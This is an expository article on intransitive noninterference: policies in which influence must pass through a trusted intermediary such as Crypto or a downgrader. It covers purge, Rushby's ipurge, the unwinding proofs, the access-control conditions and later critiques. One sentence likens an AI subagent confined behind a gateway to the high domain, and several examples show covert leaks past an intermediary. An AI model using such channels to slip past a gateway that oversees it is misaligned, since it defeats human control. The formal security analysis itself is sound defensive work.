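# Intransitive noninterference: policies that allow influence only through a trusted intermediary

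## What it means to force influence through an intermediary

Noninterference defines computer security in terms of cause and effect. One part of a system does not interfere with another if nothing the first part does changes what the second can observe. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced the concept, which worked well for military secrecy rules, under which people with a low clearance must learn nothing about what people with a higher one are doing. Intransitive noninterference is for systems in which one part may affect another, and often has to, but only through a third part that encrypts, labels or approves what passes between them.

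*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes the standard example, a controller for end-to-end encryption with four components. Plaintext messages arrive at Red, which sends the body of each message to Crypto, the encryption device. Network switches must read the header to route the message, so it travels unencrypted through a component called Bypass. Black then recombines the header and encrypted body and sends the result onto the network. The security requirement is that Red has no channel to Black except the ones through Crypto and Bypass. This rules out, for example, a region of memory that Red can write and Black can read.

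This policy is hard to state because every message Black sends begins at Red, so Red must be able to affect Black. Forbidding any effect would stop the device from working, but a rule that simply allows Red to affect Black would let plaintext straight through.

Secrecy rules usually let information move from lower classifications to higher ones but never back. *Complexity and Unwinding for Intransitive Noninterference* (Eggert, Schnoor and colleagues, 2018) points out that organisations still need some flow in the forbidden direction, for instance to distribute battle plans or answer freedom of information requests. This flow goes through a downgrader, a trusted component that may receive secret material and pass some of it down. The simplest arrangement has a high domain H, a downgrader D and a low domain L, with influence running H → D → L and no direct route from H to L. An AI subagent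 (a program that carries out part of a task for another AI system) is in the same position as H if its requests can reach the outside world only through a gateway.

### The machine and the policy

The definitions need some model of a system, and a very plain one is enough. The machine that Eggert and colleagues use has these parts:

- a set S of states, one of which, s₀, is the initial state;
- a set A of actions, which are the commands or inputs that the machine accepts;
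- a function *step*, which takes a state and an action to the next state;
- a function *dom*, which assigns each action to a domain, meaning the component, user or agent that performs it;
- a function *obs*, which gives what each domain observes in each state.

The machine is deterministic, so a state and an action determine the next state. A trace α, which is a finite sequence of actions from the initial state s₀, therefore determines the state the machine reaches, written s₀·α. Domain u observes obs_u(s₀·α) in that state. Any domain can perform any of its actions at any time. The model represents a refused command as an action that leaves the state unchanged.

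Rushby attaches an output to each action instead of an observation to each state, so a domain must act to observe anything. Zhang (2010), in *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference*, remarks that this choice is not essential for noninterference.

A policy is a relation on domains, where u → v means that u may affect v directly. Every policy is reflexive (u → u for each u), since we usually can't stop a domain from having information about itself. A policy is transitive if u → w holds whenever u → v and v → w do. The encryption controller's policy has the four arrows Red → Crypto, Red → Bypass, Crypto → Black and Bypass → Black, and it is intransitive because it lacks Red → Black.

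Noninterference was attractive because its definition does not mention files, permissions or locks. The most influential earlier work, the model of Bell and La Padula, defined security as two rules on access: a subject may observe only objects at or below its own clearance, and may alter only objects at or above it. Rushby objects that such rules describe a mechanism and give no guidance where the mechanism falls short. They also leave "observe" and "alter" undefined, so someone who swaps the two meanings can build an insecure system that satisfies both rules. A noninterference policy constrains only what domains can find out, regardless of how they do so.

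### Deleting the actions that should not matter

Goguen and Meseguer's test compares two hypothetical runs of the machine. The first executes any trace of actions, and the second executes the same trace without the actions of domains that may not affect the observer. If the observer can see a difference between the runs, the removed actions affected the observer, which the policy forbids.

The function that does the deleting goes by the name of purge. For a trace α and an observer u, purge_u(α) is what remains of α after removing each action a for which dom(a) → u does not hold. The order of the remaining actions stays the same. A machine is secure for the policy if, for every domain u and every trace α,

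obs_u(s₀·α) = obs_u(s₀·purge_u(α)).

Eggert and colleagues call this property P-security and also give a second form of it, which requires that u observe the same thing after any two traces that have the same purge for u. The two forms are equivalent. If each trace looks to u like its own purge, then two traces with the same purge look alike to u. Conversely, purging a trace a second time changes nothing, so a trace and its purge have the same purge and, by the second form, look alike to u. The second form is often more useful for reasoning because it states that u's observations may depend only on the sequence of actions by domains with an arrow to u.

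Suppose that L → H is the only arrow between two domains, and that H and L share a disk with room for one file. H's action h creates a file. L's action l tries to create one, after which L observes either success or an error. L cannot read anything H writes. Purging the trace hl for L deletes h and leaves l. L observes success after l alone but an error after hl, so the machine is not P-secure. H can send L one bit by filling the disk or leaving it empty. Nobody designed the disk for communication, and a check on who may read which file would not detect this channel.

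### Why the test fails for a downgrader

The same test can be applied to H → D → L. Eggert and colleagues describe a machine that records whether H has ever performed its action h. H and D observe a 1 as soon as h has happened. L observes 0 until D performs its action d, which releases the recorded value to L. If h has not happened, d releases a 0. D is acting as a downgrader should, so the machine should satisfy any reasonable reading of the policy.

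| Trace | What purging for L leaves | What L observes |
|---|---|---|
| no actions | no actions | 0 |
| h | no actions | 0 |
| d | d | 0 |
| dh | d | 0 |
| hd | d | 1 |

The last row breaks P-security. Since there is no arrow from H to L, purging hd for L deletes h and leaves d. L observes 0 after d alone but 1 after hd. (Eggert and colleagues compare hdl with dl, adding a final action by L.) Yet the downgrader is there to deliver that 1 to L.

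The traces dh and hd consist of the same two actions and have the same purge. In dh the secret action comes after the release, and L rightly sees nothing of it, while in hd it comes before the release, and D has passed it on. Purging cannot distinguish the two cases because it keeps or removes each action based only on who performed it, not on what happened afterwards.

Adding the arrow H → L to the policy, while leaving the test unchanged, permits too much. Purging for L then deletes nothing, so the honest downgrader passes, but so does a machine in which L observes 1 as soon as H performs h, without any action by D. In *Absorbing Covers and Intransitive Non-Interference*, Pinsky explains that neither allowing nor forbidding flow from the secret level to the confidential level describes the policy that a downgrader is meant to enforce.

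Rushby concludes that intransitive policies seem to have no useful interpretation under the 1982 definition. In the general case, a policy has A → B and B → C but not A → C. The missing arrow requires that A have no effect on C, even through B. The only satisfactory interpretation Rushby finds is that B consists of two isolated parts, B1 and B2. A can affect B1 and B2 can affect C, but nothing passes from B1 to B2. It is then more natural to treat B1 and B2 as separate domains and write the policy as A → B1 and B2 → C, which is trivially transitive.

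Zhang disagrees and offers a machine as a counterexample. The policy is u → v → w. The state is a pair of bits, both initially 0. The single action of u flips the first bit, and the single action of v flips the second. Domain v observes the first bit and w observes the second. This machine is P-secure because w's bit depends only on how often v has acted, so deleting u's actions changes nothing for w. Yet v can still pass information about u's actions to w by observing the first bit and then choosing whether to flip the second. On Zhang's reading, the old definition expresses a strict kind of channel control, in which v passes information on only after receiving it and is free to withhold it.

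Both are right about the machine. Zhang's example does contain Rushby's two isolated halves, since no step of the machine carries anything from the first bit to the second. Whoever chooses v's actions connects the two, and that person or program is outside the model. The disagreement is therefore about where the intermediary does its work. Zhang's picture fits a human censor who reads a secret document and types out a releasable version, because the typed words are themselves the actions. It doesn't fit an encryption device, whose action is something like "encrypt the next block". The result of that action depends on plaintext that Red put into the machine earlier, and P-security forbids that dependence. One could make the model P-secure by giving the device a separate action for every ciphertext it might emit. But then nothing in the model would connect the ciphertext to the plaintext, and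 the device's own program would no longer be part of the system under study. Rushby's complaint seems to stand for Crypto and for most automatic intermediaries.

### Transitive policies are clearance policies

The definition works well when the policy is transitive, and Rushby shows that the transitive policies are exactly the multilevel ones. In a multilevel policy, each domain has a clearance, and u → v holds exactly when v's clearance is at least as high as u's. The clearances are partially ordered, so some pairs may be incomparable, as with the compartments of two unrelated projects. Every multilevel policy is transitive because the ordering of clearances is transitive.

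Conversely, every transitive policy can be expressed with clearances. Two domains belong to the same class if each may affect the other, and one class is below another if some member of the first may affect some member of the second. Transitivity guarantees that this is a partial order on the classes. If each domain's clearance is its class, the multilevel rule gives back the original policy. Rushby notes that Dorothy Denning had found essentially the same result in 1976. Since clearance policies are exactly the transitive ones, no assignment of clearances can express a policy that needs an intermediary.

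The construction also shows what goes wrong if one uses clearances anyway. A realistic downgrading policy has the ordinary upward arrow L → H as well as H → D and D → L. Making it transitive means adding every arrow that follows from these, and since the three arrows form a circle, each domain ends up with an arrow to each of the others. All three then fall into one class and receive the same clearance, so adding the downgrader removes the distinction between secret and public that it was meant to enforce.

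### The first attempts

Goguen and Meseguer considered such policies in 1982. They assumed neither noninterference nor its opposite to be transitive, and they listed a rigorous treatment of intransitive flow as a merit of their approach. Rushby had by then described channel control, the kind of policy the encryption controller needs, and one of Goguen and Meseguer's examples is a formal version of it. In that version, a channel is a set of commands, and two groups of users communicate only through the channel if neither group can affect the other with any command outside the set. This definition specifies which commands may carry influence, but it does not require an intermediary between the groups.

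Another of their examples comes closer. A process a can reach a process b over a channel A1, and b can reach c and d over two channels of its own. Goguen and Meseguer read several assertions from the diagram, including that a cannot affect b, c or d except by using A1. But nothing on their list stops a from using A1 to affect c directly while b does nothing. They presented the list as incomplete and promised a method for deriving the full set in a later paper. It is hard to see what they could have added, because a further assertion that a never affects c would run into the problem of the trace hd.

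The same paper contains a third device, conditional noninterference, in which one domain's actions have no effect on another whenever the preceding commands meet some condition. The paper uses it for delegated access, where a user's command has no effect unless someone with the authority has first given that user the right to use it. This handles permission given in advance. With a downgrader, however, H acts first and D decides later, and a condition on past commands cannot depend on what D has yet to do. Partly for this reason, Zhang, who revived the idea in 2010, extended the conditions to future actions.

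Rushby judges the 1982 treatment of channel control incorrect, and says that Goguen and Meseguer recognised this in their second paper, *Unwinding and Inference Control* (1984), where they introduced several extensions. In *Nondeterministic Admissible Interference*, Mullins restates the intuition they were trying to capture, that at any point in a run, high-level actions should have no effect on low-level ones after the last downgrading action. Later definitions are close to this. But the main result of the 1984 paper was a necessary and sufficient condition for multilevel security, and secure interfaces were a side topic.

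Rushby had also tried to work without a definition. He proposed removing the mechanisms that provide the sanctioned channels from the system, and then proving that the remaining components were isolated from one another. This method was meant to verify a channel-control policy, not to specify one, and Rushby reported in 1992 that it contained a subtle flaw.

Boebert and Kain (1985), in *A Practical Alternative to Hierarchical Integrity Policies*, proposed a mechanism for building such systems that became known as type enforcement. Each data object has a type, each process has a domain, and a table lists for every pair of domain and type whether the process may read, write or execute the object. Boebert later wrote in Linux Journal's *Some Thoughts on the Occasion of the NSA Linux Release* that one structure they had in mind from the beginning was the "assured pipeline", in which some function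 such as encryption "absolutely positively has to happen" between the preparation of a message and its release. The table enforces this by preventing the preparing process from writing anything that the releasing process can read. Only the process between them can both read what the first writes and write what the second reads.

Pinsky's example of a pipeline is an office printer. A user may send a file to the printer, but the file must first go through a labeler, which marks it with its classification. The policy has arrows from user to labeler and from labeler to printer, but none from user to printer. Hoffman, Greve and Smith, in *Using Type Enforcement to Assure a Configurable Pipeline*, describe an email guard that works the same way. The administrator chooses the filters and their order, and type enforcement links these trusted components into a line with one channel in and one separate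 channel out, so the administrator can rely on mail passing through them in that order.

Work on type enforcement advanced the theory. In *Extending the Noninterference Version of MLS for SAT*, Haigh and Young (1987) needed a noninterference formulation of the type enforcement policy of the Secure Ada Target, a system design they worked on at Honeywell. They found one by changing the purge function to account for later actions in the trace. Rushby calls this the first really satisfactory treatment. He also regards it as a "historical accident" that the transitive theory came first and so came to be treated as the normal case. On this view, the intransitive theory is the general one, and clearances are a special case in which a simpler test suffices.

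### What the arrows leave open

An arrow from Crypto to Black permits Crypto to affect Black but does not require it to encrypt anything. If Crypto copied every message body from Red to Black unchanged, the system would still respect the policy graph, because everything Black received would have come through Crypto. Rushby writes in a footnote to the encryption example, "It is a separate problem to specify what those components must do."

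Eggert and colleagues explain how the two problems fit together in the encryption controller, where the overall goal is to encrypt everything that leaves except the header. The policy graph allows Red to reach Black only through Crypto and Bypass, and each of those two components has its own local policy. Crypto must encrypt all its output. Bypass must check that whatever it lets through has the structure and content of a legitimate header, since otherwise Red could write the secret into the header field. Eggert and colleagues assume that Crypto and Bypass are simple enough to verify against these local policies. They make no such assumption about Red, which may contain hostile code, or about Black, which sits at the low security level.

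This division of labour is the practical case for intransitive policies. Red may be a large, changeable body of software that nobody could hope to verify, and nobody needs to verify it if the system obeys the graph. Goguen and Meseguer objected to the "trusted processes" of their day, which were subsystems allowed to violate the general security policy. They thought it unnecessarily dangerous to let any component act on the system without restriction, and wanted designers to state and verify precise policies for how such components interact with the rest. An intransitive policy partly meets this objection by limiting the exemption to named components and named arrows, so D may pass things to L but gains no other privilege. It leaves the question of what D may pass to the local policy, although some later definitions do restrict what an intermediary can forward.

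The machine must also be proved to follow the graph, because an implementation can differ from the designer's diagram. Trusted and untrusted components often share a processor, memory or a network link to save money. Eggert and colleagues give the example of a design with a separate channel for each security level, which an engineer implements with a single multiplexer. The diagram shows no line from one level to another, but all the traffic passes through the multiplexer, and whether one level can detect another's activity depends on how the multiplexer behaves over all possible traces.

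## Allowing influence along permitted chains of actions

D acts after H in the trace hd but not in dh, so only in hd can D pass on something from H. Haigh and Young built their 1987 definition on this difference. An action by A may affect what C observes if later actions in the trace could have carried the effect from A to C along the arrows of the policy. If no such chain of actions follows, deleting A's action must not change C's observations. Rushby adopted this definition in 1992, stated it precisely and gave it a working proof method.

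Haigh and Young's requirement is hard to reject as a minimum. Suppose the policy is A → B → C and A performs an action a. The machine's state changes only when some domain acts, and A may influence C only through B. C should therefore not be able to tell whether a happened until B acts. If C can tell before then, the information bypassed B. A stricter definition might also require B to have seen whatever it passes on. *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference* (van der Meyden, 2007) sets out four stricter definitions, including P-security. Each implies Haigh and Young's, so a machine that fails their test also fails the other four.

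### Finding the chains

To apply the definition, one has to know which actions a permitted chain connects to the observer. Haigh and Young described the function that decides this only informally. Rushby replaced it with a recursive function called *sources*. For a trace α and an observer u, sources_u(α) is the set of domains from which something could reach u, directly or through others, by way of the actions in α. Write ε for the trace with no actions, and aα for the trace that starts with action a and goes on with α. Then:

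- sources_u(ε) = {u};
- sources_u(aα) = sources_u(α) ∪ {dom(a)}, if dom(a) → v for some v in sources_u(α);
- sources_u(aα) = sources_u(α) otherwise.

The function *ipurge*, short for "intransitive purge", uses these sets to decide what to delete:

- ipurge_u(ε) = ε;
- ipurge_u(aα) = a followed by ipurge_u(α), if dom(a) is in sources_u(aα);
- ipurge_u(aα) = ipurge_u(α) otherwise.

By hand, it is easiest to work backwards from the end of the trace, keeping a list of domains that at first contains only the observer. If the domain that performed an action has an arrow to a domain on the list, you keep the action and add the domain that performed it to the list. Otherwise, you delete the action and leave the list unchanged.

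In this example, the policy is A → B → C, C is the observer, a is an action of A, and b is an action of B. The table covers the traces ab and ba, each read from the last action to the first.

| Trace | Action | List so far | Arrow to someone on the list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | b | C | yes, B → C | keep b, add B |
| ab | a | B, C | yes, A → B | keep a, add A |
| ba | a | C | no | delete a |
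| ba | b | C | yes, B → C | keep b, add B |

So ipurge_C(ab) = ab and ipurge_C(ba) = b, whereas the old purge would have left b in both cases. In the trace aba, ipurge_C keeps the first a and removes the second, so it may keep a domain's command at one point in a run and remove the same command at another.

The actions in a longer chain must occur in the right order. Suppose there is a fourth domain E, with C → E, and E is the observer. Every action in the trace abc is kept. In acb, B acts too late for C to pass anything on to E, so b is removed. Since a could reach E only through B, it is removed too, leaving only c.

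Rushby notes that the recursion must start from the front of the trace, so that the function decides whether to keep an action only after processing everything that follows it. The original purge has no such restriction, because it looks only at who performed each action. Under the intransitive policy, whether A's action may legitimately affect C depends on whether B acts later, so an observer cannot tell at the moment A acts.

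### The definition and what it settles

A machine is IP-secure for a policy if, for every domain u and every trace α,

obs_u(s₀·α) = obs_u(s₀·ipurge_u(α)).

This is P-security with ipurge in place of purge. As before, an equivalent form requires that u observe the same thing after any two traces with the same ipurge. The two forms are again equivalent because purging twice has the same effect as purging once. Von Oheimb's *Information Flow Control Revisited* derives this from a lemma that a trace and its ipurge have the same sources. The lemma holds because a deleted action never added anyone to the list, so the remaining actions keep the connections they had.

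Von Oheimb shows that the two forms are equivalent for deterministic machines. The second is still more reassuring, because the first, taken literally, only prevents an observer from detecting the removal of all irrelevant actions. It doesn't explicitly cover removing only some of them or adding new ones.

The downgrader machine for H → D → L now passes. L observes 1 exactly when some h has a d after it, and ipurge_L removes only the h's after the last d, which don't affect L's observation. A machine in which L observes 1 as soon as H performs h still fails, because ipurge_L(h) is the empty trace, after which L observes 0. P-security could not distinguish these two machines, with or without an arrow H → L. In the encryption controller, an action by Red may affect Black only if Crypto or Bypass acts in between.

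The new definition agrees with the 1982 definition on the clearance policies that the older one already handled. If the policy is transitive and a chain of arrows leads from dom(a) to u, then dom(a) → u holds directly, so the original purge also keeps a. Conversely, if dom(a) → u holds, ipurge keeps a because u is always on its own list. The two functions therefore delete the same actions, and Rushby concludes that IP-security and P-security are the same property for every transitive policy. He offers this as some evidence that the new definition extends the old one correctly.

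Critics of the definition say it is too permissive. Roscoe and Goldsmith criticized it using examples of badly built downgraders, though von Oheimb replies that the problems in these examples come at least partly from the implementation errors they assumed. Van der Meyden found that the definition can let a domain learn the order of events even when no intermediary could have known that order.

### Replacing traces with single steps

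Even a machine with only a few states can have infinitely many traces, so nobody can verify IP-security by comparing runs one at a time. Goguen and Meseguer addressed the same problem in 1984 with unwinding, which replaces the claim about all traces with conditions on single steps. Rushby adapted their method to intransitive policies.

The person doing the proof first chooses, for each domain u, an equivalence relation ∼_u on the states of the machine. The intended meaning of s ∼_u t is that the states s and t look the same to u. Usually this means that certain variables, which one may call u's view, have the same values in both states. A view may contain more than u observes at the moment, since it also has to cover whatever could affect u's observations later without any further action by a domain outside the view's reach. The machine is IP-secure if the chosen relations satisfy three conditions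 for all states s and t, all domains u and all actions a (s·a is the state that a leads to from s):

- output consistency: if s ∼_u t, then obs_u(s) = obs_u(t);
- local respect: if there is no arrow from dom(a) to u, then s ∼_u s·a;
- weak step consistency: s·a ∼_u t·a must hold whenever s and t look the same both to u and to dom(a).

Output consistency ties the relations to what the domains observe. Without it, one could declare that all states look the same to every domain and prove any machine secure. Local respect means that an action leaves a domain's view unchanged unless the policy has an arrow from the acting domain to it. Both conditions are the same as in the unwinding theorem for transitive policies.

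Only the third condition is new. It means that when a domain acts, the change in u's view depends only on what was already in u's view and the acting domain's view. The theorem for transitive policies uses ordinary step consistency, which lacks the premise s ∼_dom(a) t, so there the change can depend only on u's view.

Suppose D is an honest downgrader that sees whether H has acted, and L sees the value that D last released. Take two states in which D has released nothing, one where H has acted and one where it has not. They look the same to L, but after D performs d, L observes 1 in one case and 0 in the other. This violates ordinary step consistency, even though the policy allows D to influence L. Weak step consistency does not apply to this pair, because the states looked different to D before it acted.

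The stricter condition works for transitive policies, the simpler kind, because they allow u all the information available to any domain with an arrow to u. Rushby proves that one can always choose the views to nest accordingly, so that if dom(a) → u, two states that look the same to u also look the same to dom(a). The extra premise in the weak form then holds automatically. Von Oheimb recommends the weak form for transitive policies as well, since it suffices and is easier to establish in practice. He also restricts it to actions whose domain has an arrow to u, because local respect covers the other actions.

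### Why the three conditions are enough

The proof compares a run of a whole trace with a run of its ipurge and shows that the two still look the same to u at the end. Weak step consistency applies only if the two runs also look the same to the domain that is about to act, so the proof has to follow the views of all the domains in *sources*, which are those that might still pass something to u, rather than u's view alone.

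Rushby therefore proves a more general statement by induction on the length of α. If two states s and t look the same to every domain in sources_u(α), then the state reached from s by α and the state reached from t by ipurge_u(α) look the same to u. This is immediate for the empty trace, since the only source is u. For a trace aα, suppose that s and t look the same to every domain in sources_u(aα). There are two cases.

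If ipurge keeps a, both runs perform it. Let v be any domain in sources_u(α). Before the action, the two states look the same to both v and dom(a). If dom(a) → v, weak step consistency ensures that the states still look the same to v afterward. Otherwise, local respect ensures that the action does not change v's view in either run. In both cases, the new states look the same to every domain in sources_u(α), so the induction hypothesis covers the remaining actions.

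If ipurge deletes a, only the first run performs it. Then dom(a) has no arrow to any domain in sources_u(α), since otherwise dom(a) would be a source itself. By local respect, a doesn't change the views of the domains in sources_u(α), so the first run's new state is still indistinguishable from t for all of them. The second run is still in t, so the induction hypothesis applies again.

When both runs start from s₀, the states s₀·α and s₀·ipurge_u(α) look the same to u, so by output consistency u observes the same thing in both.

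Rushby believed this to be the strongest theorem possible, but the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and Zhang observes that they correspond more closely to a property stricter than IP-security. Engineers have still found them useful. In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues surveyed formally verified systems and found that the developers of NiStar, an operating-system kernel, used these three conditions to prove noninterference for an intransitive policy. In one version of the CertiKOS kernel and one version of the Komodo monitor, the conditions are the security specification, with no separate statement about traces. Nelson and colleagues consider single-step conditions easier to understand than claims about traces, but they note that a reader has to audit the relations ∼_u to know what such a specification guarantees. These relations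 can be hard to write and check, and the definition by traces does not need them.

### Adding two registers

Rushby illustrates the conditions with a small machine. It has four domains, U, V, W and X, and the policy has the arrows U → W, V → W and W → X, so U and V may affect X only through W. The state consists of three registers, u, v and x, all initially 0. U's action sets u to 1, V's action sets v to 2, and W's action sets x to the sum of u and v. X reads x. In an insecure variant, X reads the sum of u and v directly, whether or not W has acted.

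The table compares what X reads after a full trace with what X reads after its ipurge.

| Domains that act, in order | What ipurge for X leaves | Secure machine, full trace and ipurge | Insecure variant, full trace and ipurge |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | no actions | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| U, V, W | U, V, W | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| U, W, V | U, W | 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| W, U, V | W | 0 and 0 | 3 and 0 |

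Whenever W acts last, the two machines give X the same number, so a tester who tried only those runs would never find the fault.

To prove the first machine secure, let U's view be the register u, V's view v, X's view x, and W's view both u and v. Output consistency holds because X reads only x. Local respect holds because U's action changes only u, which belongs to the views of U and W, and U has an arrow to W. The same goes for V. W's action changes only x, which X may see. For weak step consistency, the main case is W's action, which gives x a new value that depends on u and v. The condition allows this dependence because u and v are in W's view, even though they are outside X's.

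No choice of views satisfies the conditions for the insecure variant. X reads 0 in the initial state and 1 after U acts, so by output consistency the two states must look different to X. But U has no arrow to X, so by local respect they must look the same.

### The dispute over the earlier theorem

Haigh and Young had published their own unwinding theorem for multidomain security, which is their name for the property the new definition expresses. Rushby accepts the definition but rejects the theorem. The theorem has three conditions. The first two are output consistency and ordinary step consistency. The third, which Rushby calls "MDS-respects", requires that any action purgeable with respect to u leave u's view unchanged.

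The third condition is unclear because it uses the word "purgeable" without mentioning a trace. Everywhere else in Haigh and Young's paper, an action is purgeable with respect to a domain and a trace. The trace is necessary because a is purgeable for C in the trace ba but not in ab. Their proof doesn't clarify the meaning, since it is only a sketch and never uses the definitions formally.

Rushby considers whether the third condition could be stronger or weaker than local respect. If it is stronger, it forbids some actions from changing u's view even when the policy has an arrow to u. That seems implausible, since the other conditions come from the transitive theorem, and tightening the third could only reduce the range of systems the theorem covers. If it is weaker, some actions may change u's view without an arrow to u. The other two conditions would then have to limit those changes, and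 it is hard to see how they could, since neither refers to who performed the action.

The remaining reading takes the third condition to be local respect itself. The theorem is then true but adds nothing new, because its conditions are those of the transitive unwinding theorem, which Rushby proves for any policy and which establishes P-security. The register machine is not P-secure, because X reads 1 after U and W have acted, but reads 0 if the old purge deletes U's action. On this reading, the theorem could not certify that machine, or any other in which the intermediary's output depends on what it has received.

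Rushby uses the register machine to make the same point about views. W's action changes x by an amount that X's view does not determine, so ordinary step consistency fails. Enlarging X's view to include u and v does not solve the problem, because X should not be able to see those registers. X does see them in the insecure variant, so the enlarged view no longer distinguishes the secure machine from the insecure one. Rushby concludes that the theorem is probably "either false, or true but applicable to a very small class" of systems or policies. The abstract of his report calls the theorem incorrect, which goes a little further than his argument, since one cannot refute a statement whose central term has no definition. But a theorem that nobody can apply is still useless to engineers, and Rushby's own theorem does handle the example.

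After this history of failed attempts, Rushby had his proof checked by machine, using the Ehdm verification system from his own laboratory at SRI. The checked proof closely follows the induction described above. It rests on 15 definitions and 6 axioms, and the axioms all concern general matters such as lists and induction. He remarks that just writing the theory in such a language and running the type checker would have exposed a mismatch like the one over "purgeable", because a function that takes a trace cannot be used without one. The machine proof also made it easy to test whether a difference from Haigh and Young's model mattered. They attach observations to states, whereas Rushby attaches outputs to actions. When someone pointed this out, he changed the formal model to match theirs and reran all the proofs, one of which needed a slight adjustment. In 2004 von Oheimb proved a slight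 variant of the theory in a different system, Isabelle/HOL, which leaves little doubt about the theorem itself. He also found that the relations ∼_u need not be equivalence relations.

### From permissions to proof

Most systems enforce security with permissions, which determine who may read and write what. Rushby uses the unwinding theorem to show when permissions are enough to guarantee an intransitive policy. He had complained that Bell and La Padula left "observe" and "alter" undefined, so he first defines both.

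Suppose that the state consists of named objects, such as files or memory locations, each with a value. For every domain u there is a set observe(u) of objects that u may read and a set alter(u) of objects that u may write. Three Reference Monitor Assumptions connect these sets to the machine's behaviour. (A reference monitor is the part of a system that checks each attempt to use an object.)

1. What a domain observes depends only on the values of objects in its observe set.
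2. If an action changes an object, the new value depends only on the values of objects that the acting domain may observe.
3. If an action changes an object, that object is in the acting domain's alter set.

The second assumption was the difficult one to state. Let s and t be two states in which the objects that dom(a) may observe have the same values. If a changes an object in at least one of these states, that object must have the same value in both after a. The requirement excludes objects that a leaves unchanged in both states, because their values may have differed between s and t beforehand and would still differ afterward.

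The second assumption is still stricter than necessary. It forbids an action that adds one to a counter the acting domain cannot read, because the new value depends on the old one. Van der Meyden relaxes the assumption so that an object's new value may also depend on its own previous value, which allows counters and logs that a domain may add to but not read.

The assumptions make the designer account for hidden channels, such as the disk with room for one file that H could fill to signal to L. The success or failure that L observes depends on whether the disk is full, so the first two assumptions require the designer to treat that fact as an object and put it in L's observe set. H's action changes it, so the third assumption requires it to be in H's alter set too. The table then lists the hidden channel as an object that H may write and L may read.

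Given the three assumptions, Rushby needs only one condition on the permissions to prove that a machine is IP-secure. If some object is in both alter(u) and observe(v), the policy must contain u → v.

The proof defines s ∼_u t to mean that every object in observe(u) has the same value in s and t, and then checks the three unwinding conditions. Output consistency is the first assumption. For local respect, suppose that an action a changes an object v may observe. By the third assumption, dom(a) may alter that object, so the policy contains dom(a) → v. Therefore, if the policy does not contain dom(a) → v, a does not change v's view. For weak step consistency, take two states that look the same to both u and dom(a), and any object that u may observe. If a changes the object in either state, then by the second assumption it has the same new value in both. If a changes it in neither, it keeps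 the value the two states already shared.

An engineer can check the condition directly from the permission table. In Pinsky's printer example, the user must not be able to write anything that the printer reads. Boebert and Kain's type enforcement builds an assured pipeline in the same way. The theorem provides the missing proof that such a table forces everything through the labeler if the system satisfies the three assumptions.

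The corresponding theorem for P-security also requires that if u → v, then v can observe everything that u can, so that observe(u) is a subset of observe(v). This condition is needed because ordinary step consistency does not assume that the two states look the same to the acting domain, dom(a). The proof has to infer this from the fact that they look the same to the observing domain v, and it can do so only if v observes everything that dom(a) does.

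Under this condition, the policy A → B → C cannot let A influence C only through B. For A to send B anything, A must be allowed to write some object that B may read. Since B → C, C must be allowed to read that object too, and the first condition on permissions then requires the arrow A → C. Avoiding that arrow would mean stopping A from writing anything B can read, which would make the arrow A → B useless. Weak step consistency removes the need for the extra condition, so B can read A's messages even if C cannot.

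Both theorems assume that the permissions never change. Bell and La Padula had also described rules for granting and revoking access in the Multics operating system, and two of them turned out to leak information. Their model did not treat the permission table as an object, so it placed no limit on what one domain could signal to another by changing the table. Rushby does not extend his access-control theorem to such rules, but advises designers to verify each one directly against the unwinding conditions.

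## Two stricter readings of the same policy

With the policy H → D → L, IP-security allows L to learn about everything that H did before D's last action, whatever D meant to release. In *What is intransitive noninterference?* (1999), Roscoe and Goldsmith considered this definition too weak. Van der Meyden recounts that they had tried and failed to use it to reason about downgraders. They proposed another definition, based on determinism. Two decades later, programming-language researchers took the absence of an arrow from A to C to mean that A's information must not reach C at all, even through an intermediary B.

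### What a single release lets through

A file system shows how weak IP-security can be. H keeps two files, a plan and a diary, and D has one action, which publishes the plan to L. In a faulty implementation, that action also publishes the diary. Suppose H writes either 0 or 1 in the diary and D then publishes the plan. L can tell the two cases apart, but the faulty machine is still IP-secure, because D acts after H in both traces and ipurge therefore deletes nothing from either.

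Adding a copy command creates a leak even when the implementation is correct. The release action now publishes only the plan, but H, or hostile code running as H, copies the diary over the plan before D acts. D then unknowingly publishes the diary. IP-security also allows this leak because the write, copy and release form a permitted chain.

A guarded channel has a similar problem. Each message from H waits until D passes or blocks it, and a broken guard delivers it to L either way. This machine is also IP-secure, because whether ipurge keeps an action by H depends on which domains act later, not on which actions they take. The policy therefore allows H's message to reach L after a "block" just as it does after a "pass".

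Von Oheimb replies to Roscoe and Goldsmith that such failures are partly errors of implementation. That reply would apply to the faulty release and the broken guard, both of which a local policy for D ought to catch. The reply would not apply so easily to the copy command, because there every component works as designed.

### Replacing the secret user with an arbitrary one

Roscoe and Goldsmith use CSP, a notation that describes a system by the events it can take part in. CSP treats both actions and observations as events, so "L reads 1" is an event that the system allows at some moments and refuses at others.

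To test whether H affects L, one replaces H with a process called Chaos, which may perform any of H's events in any order and may stop at any time, and then hides those events. The result is the system as it appears to someone who doesn't know what H is doing. The system passes if the visible history always determines L's next events, meaning that there is no visible history σ after which an event c of L can either happen or be refused. If both were possible, H's choices might determine which one occurs.

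For an intransitive policy, one repeats the test for each domain u, hiding only the events of domains with no arrow to u. With H → D → L, the test for L hides H's events but leaves D's visible, so the past events of D and L must determine what L can do next.

The shared disk with room for one file fails this test. After L tries to create a file, "success" can occur if H left the disk empty, but not if H filled it. A system also fails the test if its own internal choices show up in L's events, even if H has nothing to do with them. This strictness matters when an implementation later fixes choices that the specification left open.

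Both faulty downgraders also fail. After the visible event "publish the plan", L can sometimes read a 1 in the diary and sometimes can't. After "block", L sometimes receives a message and sometimes doesn't. But the honest versions fail for the same reason, because what L reads after "publish the plan" depends on what H wrote there.

An honest downgrader can pass only if D's event contains the text it releases, which requires a separate event "publish t" for every possible text t. The visible history then determines what L reads. This also deals with the copy command, because the diary's text can reach L only through an event of D's that contains it. Van der Meyden calls it a very strong assumption that the action's name encodes the content. Even with this assumption, a faulty guard whose event "block m" delivers m to L would pass, since L may depend on anything D does.

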